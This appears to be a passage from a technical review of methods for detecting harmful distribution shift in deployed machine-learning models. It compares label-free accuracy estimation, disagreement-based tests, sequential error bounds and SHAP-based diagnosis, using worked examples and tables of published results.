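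Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The table gives the estimates' average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. This version of ATC uses the entropy of the probabilities as its confidence score.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | Disagreement between two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted photos | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
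| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, and on ImageNet and the reviews it was accurate enough for a tolerance of 5 points. The last row is closest to the census experiment with a missing group, because the new images show familiar classes but subtypes absent from training. An estimate wrong by 18 points on average can't show whether the error rate has risen by more than 5 points.

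An operator could also learn from past shifts how a change in the signal relates to a loss of accuracy. Garg and colleagues tried this with the change in average confidence on photos of living things. They fitted the relation on labelled shifts within familiar subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes. The average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 without fitting. An operator could fit the AUC of an explanation shift detector to past losses of accuracy in the same way, but the relation might fail on a new kind of shift, as it did on the new subtypes.

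Using a separate threshold for each class may reduce estimation error more than changing the confidence score. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests estimates of sensitivity (the share of a class's members that the model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions of that class that are correct). In one set of results for artificially shifted CIFAR-10 images, ATC with a single threshold had an average error of about 17 points, whether the score was MSP, energy or entropy. Separate thresholds for each class reduced this to 8.5 points with MSP and 11.6 with energy.

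### Could attributions improve the estimate?

If dividing the data by class helps, dividing it by attribution pattern might help too. For the lender, we could take the reference accuracy for each combination of confidence and attribution pattern and weight it by that combination's share of the new data. This would give the correct figure of 0.72.

Garg and colleagues analyze ATC using a simple example that shows how such an estimate could succeed where ATC fails. The feature x₁ determines the class, lying between 0.2 and 2 for one class and between −2 and −0.2 for the other. A second feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches that of x₁ in 90% of the reference rows. Suppose the model's log-odds are x₁ + x₂. The model is then wrong whenever the two features have opposite signs and x₁ is between −1 and 1.

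ATC sets its threshold at absolute log-odds of 0.4. Half of the rows below this threshold are classified correctly, but an equal number of rows above it are misclassified, so ATC's accuracy estimate is correct. The estimate stays correct if x₂ becomes less reliable. But if the largest values of x₁ also disappear, so do many of the correct rows below the threshold, while the errors remain.

| | x₂ matches x₁ | Absolute value of x₁ | True error | ATC estimate | Estimate from attribution patterns |
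|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 90% | 0.2 to 2 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| x₂ less reliable | 50% | 0.2 to 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| x₂ less reliable, smaller x₁ | 50% | 0.2 to 1.1 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 44.4% |

When the reference data is the background and the classes are equally common, the two attributions equal x₁ and x₂. The model is wrong on exactly the rows where the attributions have opposite signs and the one to x₂ is larger. An operator could learn this pattern from the labelled reference rows, then get the exact error rate on new data by calculating the share of rows that match it.

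The example is favorable to attributions, because the relation between x₁ and the answer never changes and the errors follow one clear pattern. It also doesn't show that attributions are necessary, because here they are identical to the inputs, so a model trained to predict errors from the inputs would do just as well.

Real data would be harder to divide. Twenty attribution patterns and five levels of confidence make 100 groups, and some would contain few labelled rows. If most of the new data fell into a group with 20 reference rows and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 7 percentage points. A pattern that never occurred in the reference data would have no accuracy estimate.

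*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) combines Shapley values with label-free performance estimation. It first estimates labels for the new data by matching new inputs to old ones, then uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among the features. It doesn't use attributions to make the estimate, so it doesn't test whether they would make it more accurate. There seems to be no published test of ATC or confidence-based estimation with groups defined by attributions.

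### Models trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for inputs on which the training data don't settle the answer. Their method, Detectron, trains new models to match the old labels but contradict the deployed model on the new data:

1. Train a model of the same kind as the deployed one. Reward it for getting the training labels right and for disagreeing with the deployed model on the new batch.
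2. Make the second reward so small that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one correct training label.
3. Remove the inputs on which the models disagree and repeat, training up to five models.
4. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one new model disagreed with the deployed one.
5. Do the same for many batches of reference data, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

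An alternative version tests the entropy of the models' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

The table shows how often each method detected shifts in medical data. The heart disease data shifted between health systems in different countries, and the tissue images shifted between hospitals. Each method had a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 20 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images |
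|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on softmax outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 87% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 13% | 32% | 64% | 14% | 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test on inputs | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Detectron's advantage was largest in small batches. For heart disease, Detectron and the classifier two-sample test used boosted trees, while the deep ensemble and the softmax tests used neural networks. Part of Detectron's advantage over the neural network methods may therefore come from the type of model.

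Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on shifts that substantially reduced performance. But they set the false alarm rate on data with no shift, and didn't test how often Detectron raises an alarm when a shift is benign. They prove only that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that the deployed model is wrong. If two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, one must be wrong, but it could be the one trained to disagree. In Mougan and colleagues' example of two features that swap ranges, the deployed linear model stays accurate. Flexible new models could easily contradict it there because there are no training data in the new range, while linear models would have much less freedom to do so. Whether this benign shift causes an alarm would therefore depend partly on the kind of model.

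There is some evidence that images on which the models disagree are more likely to be misclassified. As Ginsberg and colleagues added models and removed the disputed images from a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, accuracy on the remaining images rose. The method also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and it would give the same result in worlds A and B.

Attributions could distinguish models that make the same predictions for different reasons, like the earlier pair of networks that relied on birthplace and language. Comparing attributions might identify features to watch, but it wouldn't show which model was right. Detectron doesn't use attributions, and its experiments don't include an explanation shift detector.

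### Testing the error rate itself

Operators with some labels can test directly whether accuracy has fallen, but they have to allow for repeated testing. If a monitor runs an independent test every week, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that stay valid no matter how often the operator checks them. They calculate an upper bound on the old error rate from labelled reference data, then update a lower bound on the new error rate as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the operator chooses a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of *ever* raising an alarm is at most 5% as long as any shift is benign. The guarantee requires only independent data and a loss with a known maximum, and it covers concept shift.

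The guarantee requires many labelled rows when the harm is only slightly above the tolerance. If the error rate rises from 19% to 25% and the tolerance is 5 points, an alarm is possible only if the upper bound on the old error rate is below 20%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest way to calculate the bound, this takes about 18,500 labelled reference rows. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses and so need fewer rows. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that larger rises in loss are detected sooner on average. Zhang and colleagues' method, which needs few labels, also controls the chance of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred.

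*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the new labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. This *error estimator* only has to give most of the high-error inputs a higher score than the rest, even if its individual predictions are inaccurate. The operator can then monitor how many inputs score above a threshold.

To test the idea, Amoukou and colleagues trained random forests on four tabular datasets covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They first removed most of one subgroup from the training data, for example 80% of the rows with a value above the median for some feature, then gradually added those rows to the test data. The error estimators were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the errors, but they still flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error inputs. In almost every case,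 fewer than 25% of the flagged inputs were false discoveries, although the figure reached 40% in some.

The false alarm guarantee holds only if the share of inputs that the estimator wrongly flags doesn't rise after the shift. Suppose 20% of the reference inputs have high errors, and the estimator flags 13% of all inputs correctly and 3% wrongly. If wrong flags stay at or below 3%, the true share of high-error inputs is at least the flagged share minus 3 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm is therefore safe when more than 28% of inputs are flagged, ignoring the allowance for sampling error, because more than 25% must then have high errors.

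This caution makes the test slow to react, because the estimator finds only 65% of the high-error inputs. The estimator would flag 28% of all inputs only after the true share of high-error inputs had risen from 20% to about 38%. A smaller rise could far exceed the tolerance without causing an alarm.

The assumption about wrong flags can also fail. If a group of applicants that the model used to get wrong becomes easier to predict, the estimator will keep flagging them. A pure concept shift doesn't change the share of flagged inputs, so the test would not detect the harm. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic settings.

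Attributions are a natural input to try for the error estimator. Amoukou and colleagues write that any number correlated with error could replace the estimator's output, and suggest the predicted probability of a well-calibrated binary classifier, where values near 0.5 indicate uncertainty. An estimator trained on attributions could also learn that some confident predictions are unreliable because of the features behind them.

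But the estimator already has the raw inputs, so attributions could help only by making the pattern of errors easier to learn from limited labels. Replacing the inputs with attributions would also hide errors related to features the model ignores. Adding attributions to the inputs avoids that problem, but there seems to be no published experiment that compares using inputs alone, attributions alone, and both together.

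### Scoring alarms against harm

A monitor meant to warn of lost accuracy should catch many harmful shifts and rarely react to benign ones. The usual tests don't measure this, because they set the false alarm rate on unchanged data. Suppose two monitors have the following alarm rates, and one shift in ten is harmful.

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on unchanged data | 5% | 5% |
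| Alarms on benign shifts | 90% | 5% |
| Alarms on harmful shifts | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that an alarm after a shift means harm | 10% | 57% |

In use, nine out of ten of Monitor 1's alarms after a shift would be for harmless changes. It still ranks higher by the usual standard, because it detects more harmful shifts at the same false alarm rate. A fair comparison would set each monitor's threshold so that it raised an alarm on, say, 5% of harmless shifts, and then measure the share of harmful shifts it detected.

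The benign shifts should be about as large as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a monitor could do well by measuring only the size of the shift. The batches also need to be the same size, because a statistical test will eventually detect even a trivial shift if it has enough data. Researchers should choose the thresholds on one set of shifts and test them on another. They also need many shifts of each kind. With 20 harmful shifts, a catch rate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and it takes about 100 shifts to reduce that to 5 points.

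No single study appears to have measured whether an alarm means that accuracy has fallen for both attributions and confidence scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Amoukou and colleagues, count alarms on benign shifts as false, but they test estimates of error, not explanation shift. The closest evidence about attributions is the rough count from FMMO, where the ranking of the top features changed about as often in benign cases as in harmful ones.

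The household survey that Ding and colleagues used already has the data for a better test, including true incomes. It covers 51 places over five years, so a model trained on one state in one year could be tested on the 254 other combinations of place and year. For each one, a researcher could calculate the change in error and see which monitors raised an alarm. These wouldn't be 254 independent shifts, because neighboring years resemble each other.

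## What does an attribution monitor add after an alarm?

After an alarm, an operator needs to know what changed before responding. Attributions can help by indicating which features now affect the model's predictions differently. A confidence score is a single number, so it can't show which features are involved. If average confidence falls from 0.81 to 0.75, the reason could be older applicants, a new mix of occupations or a broken data feed.

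According to *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), standard monitoring focuses on detecting shifts, and tracing one to its source often takes a lot of manual work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that poorly explained alerts can contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff start ignoring alerts.

### The Californian model in other states

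Mougan and colleagues tested whether attributions can help diagnose a shift, using an XGBoost income model trained on 2014 data from California. They applied the model to 2018 data from California, five other states and Puerto Rico. For each place, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the model's attributions on the new data from its attributions on held-out Californians.

The detector's AUC was closest to the baseline for California in 2018, where only the year had changed, and highest for Puerto Rico. In a separate run with a linear income model, the detector's AUC for Puerto Rico was 0.74.

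To find the features responsible, they compared the detector's coefficient for each feature between California and the new state. The resamples described earlier give two sets of values for each coefficient, one from unchanged Californian data and one from the new state, and the difference is measured as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. If a coefficient varies around 0 for California and equally widely around 0.8 for another state, the distance is 0.8.

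| Distance between coefficients | Puerto Rico | Kansas | Hawaii | Minnesota | Texas | New York | California 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Race | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Occupation | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Education | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

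Place of birth was the main driver for Puerto Rico, Kansas, Hawaii and Minnesota, and its distance was largest for Kansas, so it doesn't explain why Puerto Rico stood out. Puerto Rico differed from Kansas mainly in its larger distances for occupation, age, education and marital status.

Place of birth also nearly identifies where the data came from, since most people in Puerto Rico were born there and very few Californians were. An operator who already knew the source would learn little from this diagnosis, except that the model uses birthplace and might do better without it.

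The features that drove the shift differed between tasks. When the model predicted employment, the distance for citizenship was 2.0 in Puerto Rico and below 0.05 everywhere else. When it predicted whether a commute took more than 20 minutes, Kansas had the highest detector AUC. Mougan and colleagues attribute this to features such as place of birth, race and working hours, but their heat map for this task doesn't include place of birth or working hours. The largest distance for Kansas on the map is 0.38, for race, while Puerto Rico has 0.89 for citizenship. It is therefore unclear why Kansas had the highest AUC.

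Mougan and colleagues are only partly right to argue that the drivers varied between tasks even though the shift in the inputs stayed the same, and that comparing the inputs alone could not reveal this variation. Models for different tasks do use the same feature differently, but these tasks also had different sets of features and covered different people. The task of predicting who had moved house, for example, included only people aged 18 to 35.

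### Interpreting the coefficients

A coefficient's size depends on the attribution's scale as well as on how much the attribution shifted. Suppose two independent, normally distributed attributions both rise by half a standard deviation, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 1. Without a penalty on large coefficients, a logistic regression gives the first a coefficient of 5 and the second a coefficient of 0.5, although both are equally useful for detecting the shift. Multiplying each coefficient by the attribution's standard deviation corrects for this.

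Correlation between attributions can also produce a misleading coefficient. Suppose two attributions each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first one's mean changes, rising by 0.5. The best coefficients are 1.39 and −1.11. The second feature gets a large coefficient, although the distribution of its attribution hasn't changed, because the detector uses it to cancel some of the variation in the first. An operator should compare a feature's attributions directly before concluding that that feature's attributions have shifted.

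Even a confirmed change in attributions isn't evidence that a feature caused errors, because the calculation uses no labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes an emergency department model that got worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its SHAP values showed a change in the importance of respiratory features, which makes clinical sense. But the researchers knew about the pandemic and the loss of performance from other sources, and couldn't have learned about either from attributions alone.

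### ShapShift: which groups moved the average prediction?

A list of features doesn't show which people or cases have become more common. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the model's average prediction to changes within subgroups, such as the share of graduates who work full-time. The subgroups come from the splits of a decision tree.

The small income model is equivalent to a tree that splits on education and then on working hours. In the shift where the two became correlated, half the applicants still have degrees. But the share working full-time rises from 50% to 80% among graduates and falls from 50% to 20% among the rest. The average prediction rises from 0.35 to 0.41, and ShapShift divides the increase as follows:

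- graduates: 0.5 × 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.20) = +0.09
- people without degrees: 0.5 × (−0.3) × (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.03

Comparing average attributions gives +0.03 for both education and hours, which hides the opposite changes in the two groups. The usual logistic regression detector would miss this shift. If the share of graduates had also changed, the contributions would depend on the order of the changes, and ShapShift would average over all orders, as any Shapley value does.

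For a model made of many trees, ShapShift repeats the calculation with each tree, adds a term for the part of the change that the tree's subgroups don't explain, and keeps the tree with the smallest term. For a neural network, it grows a new tree designed to keep that term small. In one example, a random forest's average predicted rate of malignant breast tumors fell by 25.3 percentage points between two periods. The unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% of the change, depending on the tree. Using the best tree, ShapShift attributed most of the fall to a larger share of cases with low scores for one characteristic of the cells.

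Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between US states and years, using five census tasks and four types of model. For each type, it left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. To check the contributions, they reweighted the old data to match the new data in one subgroup at a time and recorded the average prediction. The median correlation between these averages and ShapShift's contributions was above 0.998. Two methods that pair old rows with similar new ones scored 0.875 and 0.755 on comparable tests and took about ten times as long.

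However, they trained each model on the old and new data together, so these results don't cover the usual situation, in which a deployed model wasn't trained on the new data. ShapShift also explains only changes in the average prediction, so it can't explain a shift in which two features swap ranges and the predictions keep the same distribution. For neural networks, Bewley and colleagues warn that the tree may include a feature that is correlated with the change but that the network doesn't use.

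ShapShift can also explain a change in a model's average uncertainty, so an operator could use it to find the groups behind a fall in confidence. A confidence score alone doesn't identify a feature, but an operator doesn't have to monitor attributions to get a diagnosis.

### DriftGuard: SHAP after other detectors

Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use attributions only after an alarm. Their system monitors sales forecasts with four detectors:

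1. a comparison of recent forecast errors with earlier ones
2. statistical tests on the input features
3. an autoencoder trained on normal forecast errors
4. a running total of forecast errors that reveals a lasting change

DriftGuard raises an alarm when at least three of its four detectors agree. It then subtracts each feature's average SHAP value in the stable period from its average in the new period. Finally, it retrains the forecasts for the products whose errors have grown most.

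Three of the detectors need the actual sales figures, so every alarm depends partly on labels. That is reasonable for a shop, which knows its sales at the end of each day, but not for a lender.

Alam and colleagues tested DriftGuard on 30,490 series of daily sales from ten Walmart stores. From day 1,800, they altered the sales of a random 20% of products to simulate events such as a recession or a new competitor. DriftGuard detected 97.8% of the changes, after 4.2 days on average, with a false positive rate of 3.2%. The forecast error, measured as a share of total sales, rose from 4.8% to 19.2% and fell to 5.7% after retraining.

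They report a return of up to 417 times the computing cost, but their table gives about 384, based on an estimated saving of $3.7 million and a computing cost of $9,600.

None of these results tests the diagnosis. The detectors don't use SHAP, and DriftGuard selects products for retraining by the increase in their errors. Alam and colleagues knew the cause of every simulated change but don't report how often SHAP pointed to the right feature.

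They interpret a large increase in a feature's average SHAP value as a sign that the feature is driving the errors. But their SHAP values explain the forecast, not its error. With a fixed background, the changes in the average SHAP values add up to the change in the average forecast, whether or not the new forecasts are accurate. The model's features also didn't include the simulated causes. If a recession cuts sales by 20%, SHAP can attribute the change in the forecast to last week's sales or the monthly average, but not to the recession.

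### Diagnosis from labels and from raw inputs

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) explains the change in performance itself. Its method needs labels for both the old and the new data, and a causal graph showing which variables directly affect which others. The graph divides the data into parts that can change separately, such as the distribution of age or the distribution of vital signs at a given age. The method estimates the model's performance with every combination of old and new parts, then uses the Shapley value to divide the total change among the parts.

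Suppose a model predicts f(x) = x and this is correct in the training data, where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the new data, the mean of x rises to 2 and the true relation becomes y = 0.5x.

| What changes | Increase in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the mean of x | 0 |
| Only the relation | 0.25 |
| Both | 1.25 |

Averaging over the two orders gives 0.50 for the change in x and 0.75 for the change in the relation. An explanation shift detector would identify x as the feature whose attributions changed, and would give the same result even if the relation had stayed the same and the error hadn't risen.

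Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the Midwest and tested on 250 patients in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew age was one cause of the drop in performance. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. This was better than retraining on the combined data or on the few Southern patients alone.

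They also tested a shortcut, similar to DriftGuard's diagnosis, that finds the features that have shifted and divides the performance drop among them in proportion to their average absolute SHAP values. It gave the wrong answer on data where the causes of the drop were known. It can't assign any of the drop to a variable that the model doesn't use, or to a change in how the labels arise.

The causal method can't always be used because it needs labels, which may be missing, and a causal graph, which generally can't be worked out from the data alone. Reversing cause and effect in the graph can change the diagnosis, even when the data and the drop in performance are the same.

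Comparing the inputs directly can show which variables shifted, without labels or a graph. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes one such method, DataFix, which runs a classifier two-sample test on the inputs and uses the classifier's feature importances to find the shifted variables. Attributions also show how much the model relies on each variable. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the mean of x₁ rises by 0.2 and the mean of x₂ by 2. The shift in x₂ is larger, but the average attribution rises by 0.6 for x₁ and only 0.2 for x₂. For a linear model, an operator could get the same answer by multiplying each input change by its coefficient. Boosted trees have no such coefficients, so attributions are more useful for them.

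Neither inputs nor attributions show whether the change is real or a data error. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will leave. A fall in recorded activity could mean that customers are listening less, or that a failed database operation has replaced some of their activity with zeros. If both causes produce the same recorded values, the attributions are also the same. But a real fall in listening may require retraining the model, while the database failure requires a repair.

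Assuming the wrong source can also distort an estimate of performance. In the paper's test, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 on average when customers' behavior had changed. When the database operation had failed, its average error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that performance hadn't changed. Records from the data pipeline, such as a log of failed operations, can help distinguish the two cases.

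### Computing attributions only on flagged batches

An operator who wants attributions mainly for diagnosis can run a fast test on every batch and compute attributions only when it raises an alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches have shifted, and the fast test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 40 shifted batches and about 48 unchanged ones, so the operator computes attributions for about 88 batches instead of 1,000. If attributions take 50 times as long as the fast test, the total computing time is about 11% of what attributions for every batch would take.

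Computing attributions only after an alarm saves the most computation for models that require the slow, direct calculation of Shapley values. With the fast algorithm for trees, an operator may be able to compute attributions for every batch. The saving disappears after a lasting shift, because the initial test will flag nearly every batch until the operator updates the reference data.

The drawback is that attributions can't reveal a shift in a batch that the cheap test doesn't flag. The kinds of shift this excludes depend on the cheap test:

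| Cheap test | Shift that it misses and attributions would register |
|---|---|
| Distribution of maximum softmax probability | Part-time graduates move to full-time work |
| Distribution of predictions | Two features swap ranges and their sum stays the same |
| Each input separately | Two features become correlated and the model uses their product |

The last gap also appeared in practice. Zafar and colleagues tested the inputs of a COMPAS model one at a time and missed a subtle change in age that raised the false positive rate.

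Running the last two tests together would catch all three of these shifts but would miss others. Suppose four features are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model is f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In the reference data, x₁ and x₂ have the same sign in 70% of rows, and x₃ and x₄ in 30%. In the new data, these shares are reversed, and the two pairs are independent of each other in both samples. Each feature's distribution and the distribution of predictions stay the same, so neither test detects the shift. A linear detector trained on the attributions has an AUC of 0.78. A tree-based classifier trained on the raw inputs could also find this shift, but it would have to learn the interactions itself.

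To reduce the risk of missing such shifts, an operator could also compute attributions for every twentieth unflagged batch. In the 1,000-batch example, this would mean computing attributions for about 46 more batches. The detector would check at least one batch within the first 20 unflagged batches of a lasting shift, although it might need more than one to find the shift.

Operators could use the attributions to cancel alarms as well as explain them. This would remove many false alarms about features the model ignores, but it would also cancel a justified alarm if an ignored feature, such as birthplace in the lender example, was related to the errors.

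### False alarms from several tests

Adding tests increases the chance of catching a shift, but it can also increase false alarms. The effect depends on how the operator combines the tests. Suppose four independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate and catch 60% of shifts.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms on unchanged batches | Shifts caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 5% | 60% |
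| Any of the four | 18.5% | 97% |
| At least three of the four | 0.05% | 48% |

The FMMO framework uses the "any" rule and DriftGuard uses the "at least three" rule. An operator can keep the false alarm rate of the "any" rule at or below 5% by setting the rate of each of the four tests to 5% / 4 = 1.25%. This works even if the tests aren't independent, but the lower rate makes each test catch fewer shifts.

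Real tests are rarely independent, because they use the same data. If all four tests always gave the same result, every rule in the table would have a 5% false alarm rate. Three of DriftGuard's detectors use the same forecast errors, so voting probably reduces its false alarms by less than the table's drop from 5% to 0.05%.

The diagnosis can also flag features that have not changed. If an operator tests ten features separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. Ranking the features is riskier still, because one always comes first, even after a false alarm. Mougan and colleagues' resamples of unchanged data show how large a coefficient can get by chance. With ten features, the operator should put all the coefficients on the same scale, then compare the largest with the largest from each unchanged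 resample. Running the diagnosis on new rows, where possible, is also safer because the batch that triggered the alarm may have been unusual by chance.
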